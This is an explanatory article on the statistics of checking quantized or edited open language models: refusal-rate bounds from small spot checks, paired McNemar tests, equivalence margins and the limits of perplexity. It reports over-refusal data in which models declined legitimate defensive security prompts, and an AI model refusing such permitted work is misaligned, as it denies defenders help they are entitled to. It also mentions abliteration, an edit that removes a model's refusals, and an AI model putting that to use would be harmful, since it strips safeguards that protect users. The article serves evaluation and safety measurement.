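# Small spot checks and perplexity as evidence about modified language models

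## What a spot check of a modified model is meant to prove

A large language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Some companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can download, alter and share them. People often do this, mostly to make a model small enough to run on their own computer or to suit it to their own work. The altered model is not quite the one the company tested, so whoever made or downloaded it will want to know whether it can still do what it could before and still refuses what it should.

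People usually check a modified language model in two quick ways, with a spot check and by measuring perplexity. In a spot check, the person who made the change tries a handful of prompts, generally of their own choosing, and reads the replies. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts a reference text, and lower is better. If the replies look right and perplexity has barely changed, people conclude that the model is as safe and capable as before, but this conclusion depends on more assumptions than it appears to.

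### What people do to models

Quantization stores a model's weights at lower precision. A published model typically uses 16 bits for each weight, while a 4-bit copy rounds each weight to one of sixteen values. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, describes such a copy as about a quarter of the original's size and nearly as capable. Pruning removes weights, in practice by setting them to zero. Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Compressing LLMs*, describe pruning methods whose inventors claim to zero out 50 to 60% of a model's weights while keeping its performance.

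Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as a law firm's old letters, and it can shift every weight a little. Model editing involves no further training. Somebody works out which weights to change for one particular effect, such as replacing an outdated fact, and changes only those. Kaya, for example, needed models that would begin to answer harmful requests, and got them by "abliteration", an edit that removes the direction in a model's internal activity on which its refusals depend. People also merge two models into one, or compress the working memory that a model keeps during a conversation. Each of these modifications starts from an original and produces a modified build, meaning the exact file and settings that somebody will use.

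Someone who quantizes or prunes a model hopes to change only its size and speed, while someone who fine-tunes or edits one wants to change one thing and keep everything else the same. In both cases, the behaviours that should stay the same include many that nobody has looked at.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of downloads from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, attributes 21% of them to fine-tuned models, 16% to models given more general training, and only 4% to quantized ones. About 7% went to models that had been through two or more such steps. The 4% figure probably understates how many people run quantized models, because Hugging Face is not the only place to get them. Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, has its own library, and Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, found that its default download for several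 well-known models is a 4-bit version. One Llama 3.2 repository there shows more than 81 million downloads. Quantized models are attractive because they need less memory. In GGUF, the file format that Singh and colleagues studied, models of 1 to 14 billion weights fit into the 4 to 16 gigabytes of an ordinary graphics card.

Third parties usually make these files and give users little documentation. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and found none that recorded the full software environment used to build the file. They tried to rebuild the 4-bit files in four of these repositories from what the makers had disclosed, and matched none until they supplied settings that the makers had left out.

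The company's own test results do not help much here either, because they describe the original model. They come mostly from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. Singh and colleagues know of no standard model card (the fact sheet published with a model) that also lists scores for the quantized versions. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that 100 model cards on Hugging Face often mentioned safety evaluation but rarely covered it in any depth. So a person with a new modified model has no score for it and wants some assurance quickly.

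### Security compliance

"Safe" is too broad a term to test, so this section considers security compliance, which is how often a model handles security-related requests as its policy requires. Such a policy nearly always requires the model to refuse to help someone break into a stranger's server, but to help the server's administrator patch it or an analyst work out what a piece of malware did.

These requests look alike. A request to scan some code for vulnerabilities may come from the code's owner or from someone who stole it. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, therefore argue that a refusal policy has to weigh how much an answer would help an attack against how much it would help a defence. They add that existing safeguards block defenders and let through attackers who disguise their purpose.

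The refusal rate is the share of a stated set of harmful requests that a model declines, so a higher rate is better. Over-refusal, which should be low, means declining a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, collected 2,390 prompts that students had typed while defending live systems in a sanctioned American college competition. All were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them, including 43.8% of those about system hardening (closing off a machine's weak points) and 34.3% of those about malware analysis. The models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words like "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. They also refused more often when students explained that they had permission.

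The three models in that study date from 2024, so the exact rates may well be out of date, but the point about measurement still holds. A model that refused everything would have a perfect refusal rate on any list of harmful requests, and it would be useless to security professionals who defend computers.

"Compliance" has two nearly opposite meanings in this field. A security officer says that a model complies when it follows the policy, which often means refusing. Most researchers who write about refusal say that a model complies when it does what the user asked. Campbell and colleagues therefore use "harmful compliance" to mean a failure, and when Kaya reports that a model complies less often with harmful prompts, that means it refuses more often. It is simplest to keep "security compliance" for the officer's sense and otherwise to say that a model answers a request or helps with it.

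Someone or something, called the judge, also has to decide whether a reply is a refusal. The judge can be a person, a rule that looks for phrases such as "I can't help with that", or a second language model that reads the reply and labels it. The labels differ from study to study. Campbell and colleagues count an evasive, generic answer as a kind of refusal. Kaya uses a model to sort replies into complying, partly complying, not complying and incoherent. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, uses only two labels, refusal and compliance.

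### How people check modified builds

In 2023 Jaiswal and colleagues complained that most, if not all, of the recent successes in pruning and quantization rested on perplexity as the main measure of performance. They were describing research papers, but the instructions that ordinary users follow still use it too. llama.cpp's *Perplexity*, the documentation for the measuring tool in the software on which Ollama runs, says that the project's contributors use perplexity mainly to judge how much quality a model has lost to quantization and similar changes. By convention they measure it on Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The documentation for Qwen, a widely used family of open models, describes the same test on wiki text, but a footnote concedes that this is not a good evaluation set for instruct models, which are the ones people chat with.

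The record on safety is patchier. Kadadekar writes that people often screen quantized models for quality first and test safety "only later, if at all". Kaya writes that people usually check only a 4-bit copy's capability, and that its refusals are "taken on trust". Both papers have a single author and are about small open models. Kadadekar's remark comes from the abstract and Kaya's from the introduction, and neither author counted how often this happens. But both know the field, and nothing in the documentation above contradicts them.

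The nearest thing to a count of how many people do spot checks is a survey in *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026). It asked 51 volunteers whether they had ever "vibe-tested" a model, meaning judged it by trying their own prompts on it, and about 82% had. The volunteers were recruited through social media, nearly all of them were technical people, and the question was about models in general rather than modified ones. The survey makes it plausible that most such people would spot-check a new build, but it doesn't show how many do or how many include harmful requests.

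### An invented example

In this invented example, a developer makes a 4-bit copy of a chat model. She writes ten harmful security requests and gives them to both the original and the copy, which refuse all ten. She then measures perplexity on Wikipedia text and gets 6.40 for the original and 6.45 for the copy. She concludes that the model's safety and capability are unchanged, says so in the release notes, and uploads the file.

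The example gives her favorable results, so if her conclusion does not follow, poor numbers are not the reason. She has done more than most people by testing refusal at all, if Kaya is right about the usual practice. Her model's perplexity also rose by less than 1%. In measurements published by llama.cpp, the perplexity of Llama 3 8B rises from 6.23 at 16 bits to 6.41 in a common 4-bit format, an increase of nearly 3%, and by about as much as hers at 5 bits.

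Her checks are useful because they took a few minutes and would very probably have shown her if the file was broken, which does happen. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) tested all 305 eligible downloads across 15 lines of code-writing models in Ollama's official library. Seven were effectively unusable. Six of them solved none of 164 programming tasks and the seventh solved six, although higher-precision versions of the same models did fine. The broken builds produced bad text at normal speed, without crashing or refusing.

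Comparing files would not have exposed the seven broken builds either. Patodiya rebuilt five of them from the original weights by the same recipe and got identical weights, so the fault came from the recipe, not from storage or transit. One has to run such a build and read its output, but a screen of 15 tasks, with about 30 seconds of generation per file, was enough to identify all seven. Patodiya further examined 66 downloads that had passed the screen and found none broken. The screen used programming tasks rather than harmful requests, but a build in that state would be very unlikely to produce ten clean refusals.

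Perplexity also makes severe damage obvious. One of Kaya's own 4-bit builds, of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, came out so badly that the average log-probability it gave to each token of some harmless text fell by 9.3. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative of that average, so it rose by a factor of more than ten thousand.

So if the developer had written "the file works", there would be little to argue about. Fifteen tasks are enough to tell a working model from a broken one because the working one solves nearly all of them and the broken one nearly none. What she wrote was that nothing had changed, which is a claim about differences far smaller than that, and about many prompts she never tried. To get there from ten refusals and a perplexity of 6.45 she needs all of the following:

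1. Ten answers are enough to reveal a model's refusal rate.
2. If the original and the copy refuse equally many requests, their refusal rates have not come apart.
3. Each answer is stable, so that the model would refuse again on another try, and the judge (here the developer herself) has labelled it correctly.
4. The ten requests stand for the requests that the model will meet in use, including the legitimate ones, of which she tried none.
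5. If perplexity holds steady, so does capability.
6. If perplexity holds steady, so does safety.

A sensible person could make any of these assumptions without noticing, and several may even be true for some models and some modifications. But they support one another less than their number suggests. The refusals support her claim about safety only if all the listed assumptions about the prompts and the answers hold. Her claim about capability rests on perplexity alone. The idea that steady perplexity means steady safety is a separate assumption. It is tempting to anyone who suspects that ten prompts are too few, because a perplexity run averages over many thousands of tokens and so at least looks like a large sample.

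## What ten refusals out of ten can show

The developer's first assumption was that ten answers are enough to reveal a model's refusal rate. To test it alone, we can grant her other assumptions for now, so that she drew her ten requests randomly and independently from all the harmful requests the copy will meet, and labelled every reply correctly. The copy's failure rate, p, is the probability that it helps with a harmful request drawn this way, so a refusal rate of 95% means p = 5%. She saw no failures in ten replies and wants to know which values of p she can rule out.

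### The highest failure rate that a clean run allows

A model that helps with a fraction p of harmful requests refuses n independent ones in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If the developer's copy helps with 5% of harmful requests, it passes a ten-prompt check with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%. The probability is 35% if it helps with 10% of them, and 11% if it helps with 20%.

To turn this into a bound, look for the failure rate at which a clean run becomes surprising. By convention "surprising" means a probability of 5%, so set (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solve for p:

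p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 10 this comes to 26%. A model with a higher failure rate would have passed her check less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this figure an exact one-sided 95% upper confidence bound, where "exact" means calculated from the probabilities above without approximation.

The bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p for small p. This approximation, called the rule of three, slightly overestimates the bound for ten prompts and is very accurate for a hundred.

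| Prompts, all refused | Exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Rule of three (3/n) | Chance that a model failing 5% of the time passes them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% | 77% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 60% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% | 36% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% | 0.6% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% | less than 1 in a million |

Each further tenfold reduction in the bound requires ten times as many prompts. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written text, gives 2,995 as the number of clean trials needed to get the bound below 0.1%.

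Medical researchers have used the rule of three for decades, because a small drug trial in which nobody falls ill raises the same problem. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety practice, the medical literature first discussed the rule in 1975, and regulators now expect companies to apply it when a suspected side effect has not turned up. The review also cautions that the rule can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is. Likewise, the developer's 26% is only an upper limit, and her copy's real failure rate may well be 1% or zero, but ten prompts are too few to tell.

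"95% confidence" describes the method, meaning that somebody who computed such bounds for many models would find the true failure rate under the bound at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that this model's failure rate is below 26%. *Two Conformal Constructions* warns against that reading and adds that the number of trials must be fixed before seeing any results. The developer could easily break the spirit of that condition without noticing, for example by making five copies with slightly different settings and releasing one that passes. If each copy fails 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of the five refuses all ten times is 99%, so her result would be almost no evidence of a low failure rate.

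She could accept a lower confidence level. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a note on early medical trials, recommends a zero-event formula that works at any confidence level, which is useful for small pilot studies. Her bound drops to 15% at 80% confidence and rises to 37% at 99%, but even 15% is far too high to support calling the model "unchanged".

A clean run can still support a limited claim. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a test of an AI evaluation procedure produced no false alarms among 20 components. The paper reports an exact upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate and declares a pass only in the sense that this is below the 20% tolerance in its original plan. It explicitly declines to claim that the procedure has no false alarms. By the same standard, our developer could honestly have written in her release note that her copy refused ten harmful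 requests out of ten, and that its failure rate on requests like these is below 26% with 95% confidence.

### Why the textbook formula reports certainty

Most introductory courses teach a different formula for error bars, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For yes-or-no results, the standard error is the square root of r(1 − r)/n, where r is the observed rate and n is the number of prompts. With ten refusals out of ten, r is 1, so the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Taken literally, this means there is no uncertainty about the refusal rate, and one refusal to a single prompt would give the same result.

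The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that the average of independent observations follows a bell curve more closely as their number grows. Ten observations are too few for the bell curve to be a good approximation, especially when the true rate is close to 0 or 100%, because most results then fall at or near that limit. To measure how much this matters, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, picked 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 sets of test results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 data sets in all. Because they knew the true rate behind every data set, they could count how often each kind of interval contained it.

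A 95% interval should contain the true rate 95% of the time. With 100 questions, the textbook intervals contained it 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer questions. A direct calculation for ten questions, also assuming that all true rates are equally likely, gives about 77%. Most of the shortfall comes from scores of 0 and 10. Under that assumption, all eleven possible scores are equally likely, and these two produce an interval of zero width, which is bound to miss the true rate.

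The bootstrap, a popular alternative, does no better here. It resamples the data repeatedly and measures how much the average varies. If all ten replies are refusals, every resample also consists of ten refusals, so the average never varies and the interval has zero width. Bowyer and colleagues show both methods producing zero-width intervals on real results, including those from a 2025 mathematics contest with 15 questions.

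They recommend either the Wilson interval, an approximation designed for yes-or-no data, or a Bayesian interval. For no failures in ten, the Wilson interval puts the upper end of the failure rate at 28%. They consider the exact interval too cautious because it guarantees at least 95% coverage and usually delivers more, which makes it wider. Standard software gives 31% for the exact method rather than 26%, because it computes a two-sided interval by default and reserves only 2.5% for each side. Only unsound methods would give the developer a failure rate of zero, and the differences between the sound ones hardly matter to her, because they all allow a rate as high as about a quarter.

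In their position paper, Bowyer and colleagues concede that the textbook formula is fine for benchmarks with thousands of questions. But they argue that the better methods are just as easy to use and need no extra resources, so nobody needs to work out how many questions are enough for the textbook formula. That seems right, especially for a spot check, which has so few questions.

### What a prior adds

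Bayesian intervals have the meaning that people usually, and wrongly, give to confidence intervals. Given the results, there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below a Bayesian 95% upper bound. Calculating this bound requires a prior, which specifies how probable each failure rate was before the test.

Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After ten refusals and no failures, the probability that the failure rate exceeds x is (1 − x)^11. Setting this to 0.05 gives x = 1 − 0.05^(1/11), or about 24%. The exact method would give the same bound for eleven refusals out of eleven, so the prior has the same effect here as one extra refusal. The mean of the updated distribution is 1/12, which is also the probability, on these assumptions, that the copy will help with the next harmful request she draws.

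The uniform prior is arguably unrealistic. It gives even odds that the copy will help with more than half of all harmful requests, and few people would expect that of a chat model trained to refuse them. Suppose the developer instead starts from a more realistic prior, with an average failure rate of 2% and a 95% probability that the rate is below 5.9%. (This is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and 49, in the notation that Bowyer and colleagues use.) After her ten refusals, the 95% bound falls to 5.0%.

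This bound is much lower than 24% almost entirely because of her prior, which put it at 5.9% before she ran any prompts. That prior rests on her belief that the copy behaves like the original, which is what she was supposed to be checking. Bowyer and colleagues stick to uniform priors for a related reason, since they want the error bars to reflect the test results rather than what somebody already believed about the model.

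### Finding a failure and excluding one

A single harmful reply among the ten, correctly labelled, would have proved that the copy can produce one, no matter how many refusals followed. A run of refusals can't prove that the copy is unable to produce one, because any such run is compatible with some failure rate above zero as well as with a rate of exactly zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that where no harmful reply appeared in its own samples, the lower end of the exact interval was zero.

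One failure in ten proves that the copy can fail, but gives only a rough idea of how often. The exact 95% lower bound on the failure rate is 0.5%, and the upper bound is 39%. The copy might be about as safe as any model on the market, or it might help with more than a third of the harmful requests it gets.

Even a small sample can reveal a high failure rate. If all ten prompts had produced failures, the same reasoning that put the failure rate below 26% after ten refusals would put it above 74%, and nobody would need a larger test to decide against releasing the build. A build that helped with half of all harmful requests would refuse ten out of ten only once in 1,024 tests. If somebody had wrecked the copy's refusals, deliberately or by accident, the developer would almost certainly have noticed with ten prompts.

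The strength of a clean run as evidence depends on which failure rates one wants to tell apart, and it can be measured by how much more probable the run is under one rate than under another. Ten refusals out of ten are over 900 times more probable if the copy fails 1% of the time than if it fails 50% of the time, but only 1.3 times more probable if it fails 2.5% of the time than if it fails 5%. The ten prompts therefore help show whether the copy is broken, but they barely change the odds in the second comparison, which is much closer to the claim in the release notes.

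Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same ratio to full-sized safety tests. The paper is a single-author preprint from a company's research lab, but anyone can check its arithmetic. Kaur takes two possible failure rates, one twice the other, and calculates how many clean prompts it takes to favour the lower one. If the higher rate is 1%, 138 clean prompts double the odds in favour of the lower rate, and 458 multiply them by ten. AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful prompts, is long enough for both. If the higher rate is 0.1%, 520 clean prompts multiply the odds by only 1.3, about as much as the developer's ten prompts did for 5% against 2.5%.

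Kaur concludes that one failure doesn't always outweigh a clean sheet. A model that fails 1% of the time should produce about five failures in 520 prompts, so only one failure is evidence for the lower of the two rates being compared, and a clean sheet is stronger evidence still. For 520 prompts, a clean sheet is the more informative result whenever the higher rate is above about 0.13%. By Kaur's formula, the threshold for ten prompts is about 7%.

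The spot check is still weak evidence, but the claim that "one failure proves more than any number of refusals" is true only of whether the model can fail in this way at all. To estimate how often it fails, the developer has to count both failures and refusals.

### Failures too rare for a spot check

Some failures matter even at rates far below 1%. Suppose the copy helps with one harmful request in 10,000. A test with 100 prompts would find no failures 99% of the time, and it would take about 30,000 prompts without a failure to lower the upper bound to that rate. Yet the copy would help with about 100 of every million harmful requests. One person running the file at home will never send it that many, but the users of a popular file might. The Llama 3.2 repository has 81 million downloads, so one harmful request for every 81 downloads would add up to a million.

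There is good evidence that small open models have rare failures of this sort. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on 313 plainly worded harmful requests. They first took one reply per request, with the model always choosing the most probable next token, and then took 10,000 replies per request with ordinary random sampling. The share of requests that drew at least one harmful reply rose from 1.6% to 74% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 0.3% to 18% for Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five.

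At least one harmful reply in 10,000 is a very low threshold, and a language model judged the replies. If it wrongly labelled one harmless reply in 10,000 as harmful, those errors alone would produce a figure of about 63%. The result for Olmo suggests that the judge was more accurate than this. Even if all the Olmo replies it labelled harmful were actually harmless, its error rate would be only about 1 in 50,000, much too low to explain Llama's 74% unless the judge is less accurate on Llama's replies. So most of the effect is probably real.

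Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model gives harmful answers without generating 10,000 replies to every prompt. They need 10 to 20 times fewer because they sample from a version of the model that they have pushed towards such answers, then weight each reply by how much more or less probable it is under the model being tested. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, which anyone who modifies an open model has.

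That deals with rare failures on a known request, but a developer would also like to know about requests she hasn't tried. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a test of a few hundred requests to try to predict what will happen over many thousands. Most of them work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models they tested.

Two requests may both be refused in a test, even though one would succeed once in a hundred tries and the other once in a billion. Jones and colleagues call this chance of success the request's elicitation probability, and they measure it for every request in the test. They look only at the riskiest requests, because most of the danger at scale comes from those. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share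 of requests that reach a given score falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

Suppose the riskiest request in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 10^−8, and the riskiest in a thousand has one of 10^−6. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If the line holds, the exponent shrinks by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests, to 4.5 and then to about 3.4. The riskiest request in 100,000 would then succeed about once in 2,400 tries, although nothing in the original test came close to succeeding.

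Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts by having a model write up to 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. Of these forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value, as were 86% of those that used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. The forecasts underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

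These results are respectable for such a hard problem, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Nearly three quarters of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, so some of the others must have been off by far more than that average. In most of the experiments, "success" meant the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation to measure. In a smaller experiment with complete sampled replies, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest request would succeed on more than half of its tries.

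The extrapolation also depends on assumptions that Jones and colleagues acknowledge. The test requests and the later ones must come from the same source, so the method does not account for attackers who change their wording once they see what works. The sample must be large enough to reach the part of the range where the line is straight. The line is fitted to ten points, so a different sample of requests can change its slope noticeably. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude. They expect the line to continue beyond that but have not shown it.

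Our developer could use this method, since she has the weights and can read the probabilities it needs. She would have to write more prompts, however. Her current ten are just the requests she happened to think of, but if she wrote several hundred, she could learn something about the extremes from the ten riskiest.

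## How to tell a real change from chance

With only ten prompts, chance can easily give equal scores to two builds with quite different refusal rates, or different scores to two builds with the same rate. The developer therefore can't rely on her second assumption, that if the original and the copy refuse equally many requests, their refusal rates are still the same. She needs to know how big a difference must be before chance becomes a poor explanation, and what it would take to show that there is no difference worth worrying about. We still assume that she drew the prompts at random and labelled every reply correctly.

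### Only changed labels count

She did one useful thing, perhaps without thinking about it, which was to give both builds the same prompts. Each prompt then falls into one of four groups:

| | Copy refuses | Copy helps |
|---|---|---|
| **Original refuses** | a | b (losses) |
| **Original helps** | c (gains) | d |

With n prompts in all, the original's refusal rate is (a + b)/n and the copy's is (a + c)/n. The shift is the copy's rate minus the original's. The a terms cancel, leaving (c − b)/n. Which build refuses more therefore depends only on the flips, the prompts whose label differs between the builds, and not on the prompts that both refuse or both answer.

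The statistician Quinn McNemar built a test on this observation in 1947. In its exact version, if the two builds have the same refusal rate, a flip is as likely to be a loss as a gain, so the number of losses behaves like the number of heads when a fair coin is tossed once per flip. The p-value is the probability that a fair coin would give a split at least as lopsided as the one observed, and a result is "significant" if the p-value is below the usual 5%.

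The same arithmetic works for right and wrong answers. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) compares builds of a model with 7 billion weights on 67 tasks in Polish that require the model to use software tools. The 8-bit build solved 30 tasks and the 4-bit build solved 34, with 12 flips, eight in favour of the 4-bit build and four against. A fair coin gives a split at least this uneven, in either direction, 39% of the time, so the improvement could easily be luck. The 2-bit build solved ten tasks, with 21 losses against the 8-bit build and one gain. A fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about once in 90,000 attempts.

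### Why ten prompts detect so little

Suppose the copy had helped with five of the ten requests that the original refused, and had refused none that the original helped with. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all five would go the same way with probability 2/32, or 6.3%, which isn't significant at the 5% level. For six changes the probability is 2/64, or 3.1%, which is significant. So with ten prompts, a two-sided test at that level cannot detect an observed fall in refusals of less than 60 percentage points, and the fall has to be larger still if the copy refuses any request that the original helped with. If the copy's true refusal rate had dropped from 100% to 80%, the ten prompts would have given a significant result 0.6% of the time.

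She could use a less strict test. If she only wants to know whether the copy refuses less often, she can use a one-sided test, which halves the p-value, so five losses are enough. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, also argue that the exact test is too cautious in small samples. They recommend the "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. With both changes, four losses and no gains would be significant, but that is still a fall of 40 points.

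Her result contained no flips, so the coin-toss test can't be used. The bound from the previous section still applies if we count flips instead of failures. With no flips in ten prompts, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 26% of prompts flip. A shift can't be larger than the flip rate, so she can rule out a shift of more than 26 percentage points, but not one of 20.

### How many prompts a given shift requires

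The probability that a test detects a shift of a given size is its power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. To find how many prompts this takes, let f be the flip rate, s the true shift and N the number of prompts. If there is no true shift, the measured one varies around zero with a standard error of √(f/N). A one-sided test at the 5% level calls the result significant when it exceeds 1.645 standard errors. To clear that bar 80% of the time, the true shift has to lie a further 0.842 standard errors above it, or 2.49 in all. Setting s = 2.49 × √(f/N) and solving for N gives

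N = 6.18 × f / s²

*When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) derives a power formula for testing modified models. With this formula, at a flip rate of 10%, detecting a 5-point shift requires about 250 prompts and detecting a 2-point shift requires about 1,550.

For a two-sided test, the constant 6.18 becomes 7.85. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, use the two-sided version to calculate the smallest shift that a test of a given size can detect. At a 10% flip rate and 80% power, that shift is 8.9 points with 100 questions and 4.0 points with 500. They say that the mathematics dates from the 1960s and that their contribution is applying it to quantized models.

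Zhuang and colleagues' own pilot study shows why it matters to keep the individual answers. They compared four models at 16 and 4 bits on four benchmarks, with 500 questions for each comparison, but saved only the totals. The largest difference was 3.2 points. That is large enough to detect reliably if 5% of answers flipped, which puts the threshold at 2.8 points, but too small if 10% did. They could not count the flips from the totals, so they could not tell whether the difference was above the threshold.

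A higher flip rate makes a shift of a given size harder to detect, because the extra flips are split equally between losses and gains and only add noise. Testing both builds on the same prompts helps because it usually keeps flips fairly rare. For a model that gets half its answers right and has a 10% flip rate, Kübler and colleagues calculate that treating the two runs as separate samples would make the standard error 2.2 times too large. By the same calculation, a test that actually used separate sets of questions would need five times as many questions per build to get the same precision.

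Kübler and colleagues also recommend leaving out questions that are unlikely to flip, because these lengthen the test without helping to reveal a loss. They ran a model ten times with some randomness on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions, and found 5,604 that it always got right or always got wrong. The remaining questions still accounted for 86% of the flips caused by a 4-bit build. If the developer's ten requests were so blatantly harmful that the original model never came close to answering them, they were about the worst she could have chosen for detecting a small change. But a test made up only of borderline requests will probably show a bigger shift than users would see.

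### "No significant difference" and "no difference"

If the developer now runs 100 prompts and gets a p-value of 30%, she still can't conclude that the model hasn't shifted. There may be no shift, or the test may have too few prompts to detect one. Her ten-prompt test would have missed almost any shift. If her release notes say only "no significant difference", readers may think the test showed that there was none.

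To show that nothing important has changed, she assumes that there is a difference large enough to matter and looks for evidence against it, as *Equivalence Tests*, a primer on the method, explains. She first sets an equivalence margin, the largest shift she will still count as unimportant. She then runs two one-sided tests, one against a fall as large as the margin and one against an equally large rise. If both are significant at 5%, she can call the builds equivalent within that margin.

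*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* gives a simpler rule that leads to the same answer: the builds are equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for the shift lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% chance of error on its side.

With a 5-point margin, a 10% flip rate and no true shift, about 340 prompts give an 80% chance of passing. This is more than the 250 needed to detect a 5-point shift because the interval can extend past the margin at either end. Each end can therefore take up only half of the 20% risk of failure, which raises the 6.18 in the formula to 8.56. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, a neuroscience paper, splits the risk in the same way when it sets its equivalence bounds.

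*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026), a single-author preprint, includes tables of sample sizes for such tests, but Singh calculates them with 6.18, so they should be nearly 40% larger. In our example, using 6.18 gives about 250 prompts, which leaves only about a 60% chance of passing. As Singh points out, these sizes also apply only if the true shift is exactly zero. If the copy really refused 2 points less often, it would have only 3 points to spare, and the developer would need nearly 700 prompts.

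She could reasonably decide that only a fall in refusals of harmful requests matters. She would then need just one of the two tests, with about 250 prompts. She would have to test separately for a rise in refusals of legitimate requests.

She can't determine the right margin from statistics, because it depends on what the requests are and how many people will use the file. Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts she needs. She should choose the margin before she sees any results. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tests for equivalence on 542 programming tasks with a margin of 3 points, and discloses that this was "chosen after seeing the data". The paper deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers can't know whether different data would have led to a different margin.

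Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, taken from research papers, model cards and software documentation. None included a margin, set in advance, for how much worse the compressed model could be. Ten relied on words such as "negligible", and the other six cited a result that had already been measured. Singh does not say that any of the claims is false, and thinks several are very probably correct.

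Singh also collected 1,707 comparisons between original and compressed models from public records of benchmark answers. With a margin of 2 points, only 7% of them showed equivalence and 23% showed a significant difference. About 71% showed neither, so those tests were too small to settle the question. The counts imply that 11 comparisons showed both equivalence and a significant difference, which is possible because a large enough test can establish that a change is real but too small to matter.

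### The dispute over flips

A compressed model can score the same as the original and still get many different questions right. In 145 of Singh's comparisons, the two models had the same accuracy (share of correct answers), but in 128 of these some answers had changed between right and wrong. In the most extreme case, out of 198 questions, a 4-bit build got 34 wrong that the original had got right, and 34 right that the original had got wrong. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 1 for that result, although about a third of the answers had changed between right and wrong. Researchers disagree about whether such changes matter.

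In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) tested six quantization methods on seven benchmarks. Accuracy generally stayed within 2 points of the original model's, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Other kinds of compression gave similar results. When they removed a model's last layers one by one, its accuracy barely changed at first, but the number of flips rose steadily.

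Losses and gains balance surprisingly well, given that a multiple-choice question has several wrong answers and only one right one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. The gap is usually smaller when the model is wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more often. In a 4-bit build of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, 13.2% of the original's wrong answers changed, compared with 5.0% of its right ones. When a wrong answer changes, it also becomes the right one somewhat more often than it would by chance.

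Dutta and colleagues argue that somebody who compresses a model wants a replacement for the original, so a test should measure how much the two differ as well as how good each one is. They propose the flip rate as a simple measure of that difference. To show that the difference matters, they had the models write answers to 80 two-part questions and had GPT-4 score the answers out of 10. The 70-billion-weight Llama 2 scored 7.43, and its compressed versions scored between 6.80 and 7.23. The researchers also read the answers and found the compressed models clearly worse.

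This evidence is suggestive but not strong. Some compressed versions of a smaller Llama 2 scored higher than the original. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to noise in GPT-4's scoring, and the same noise could explain some of the drops in score. They concede that their own reading was subjective. They describe flips as "only a warning" that behaviour has changed, which may or may not lead to worse results in use.

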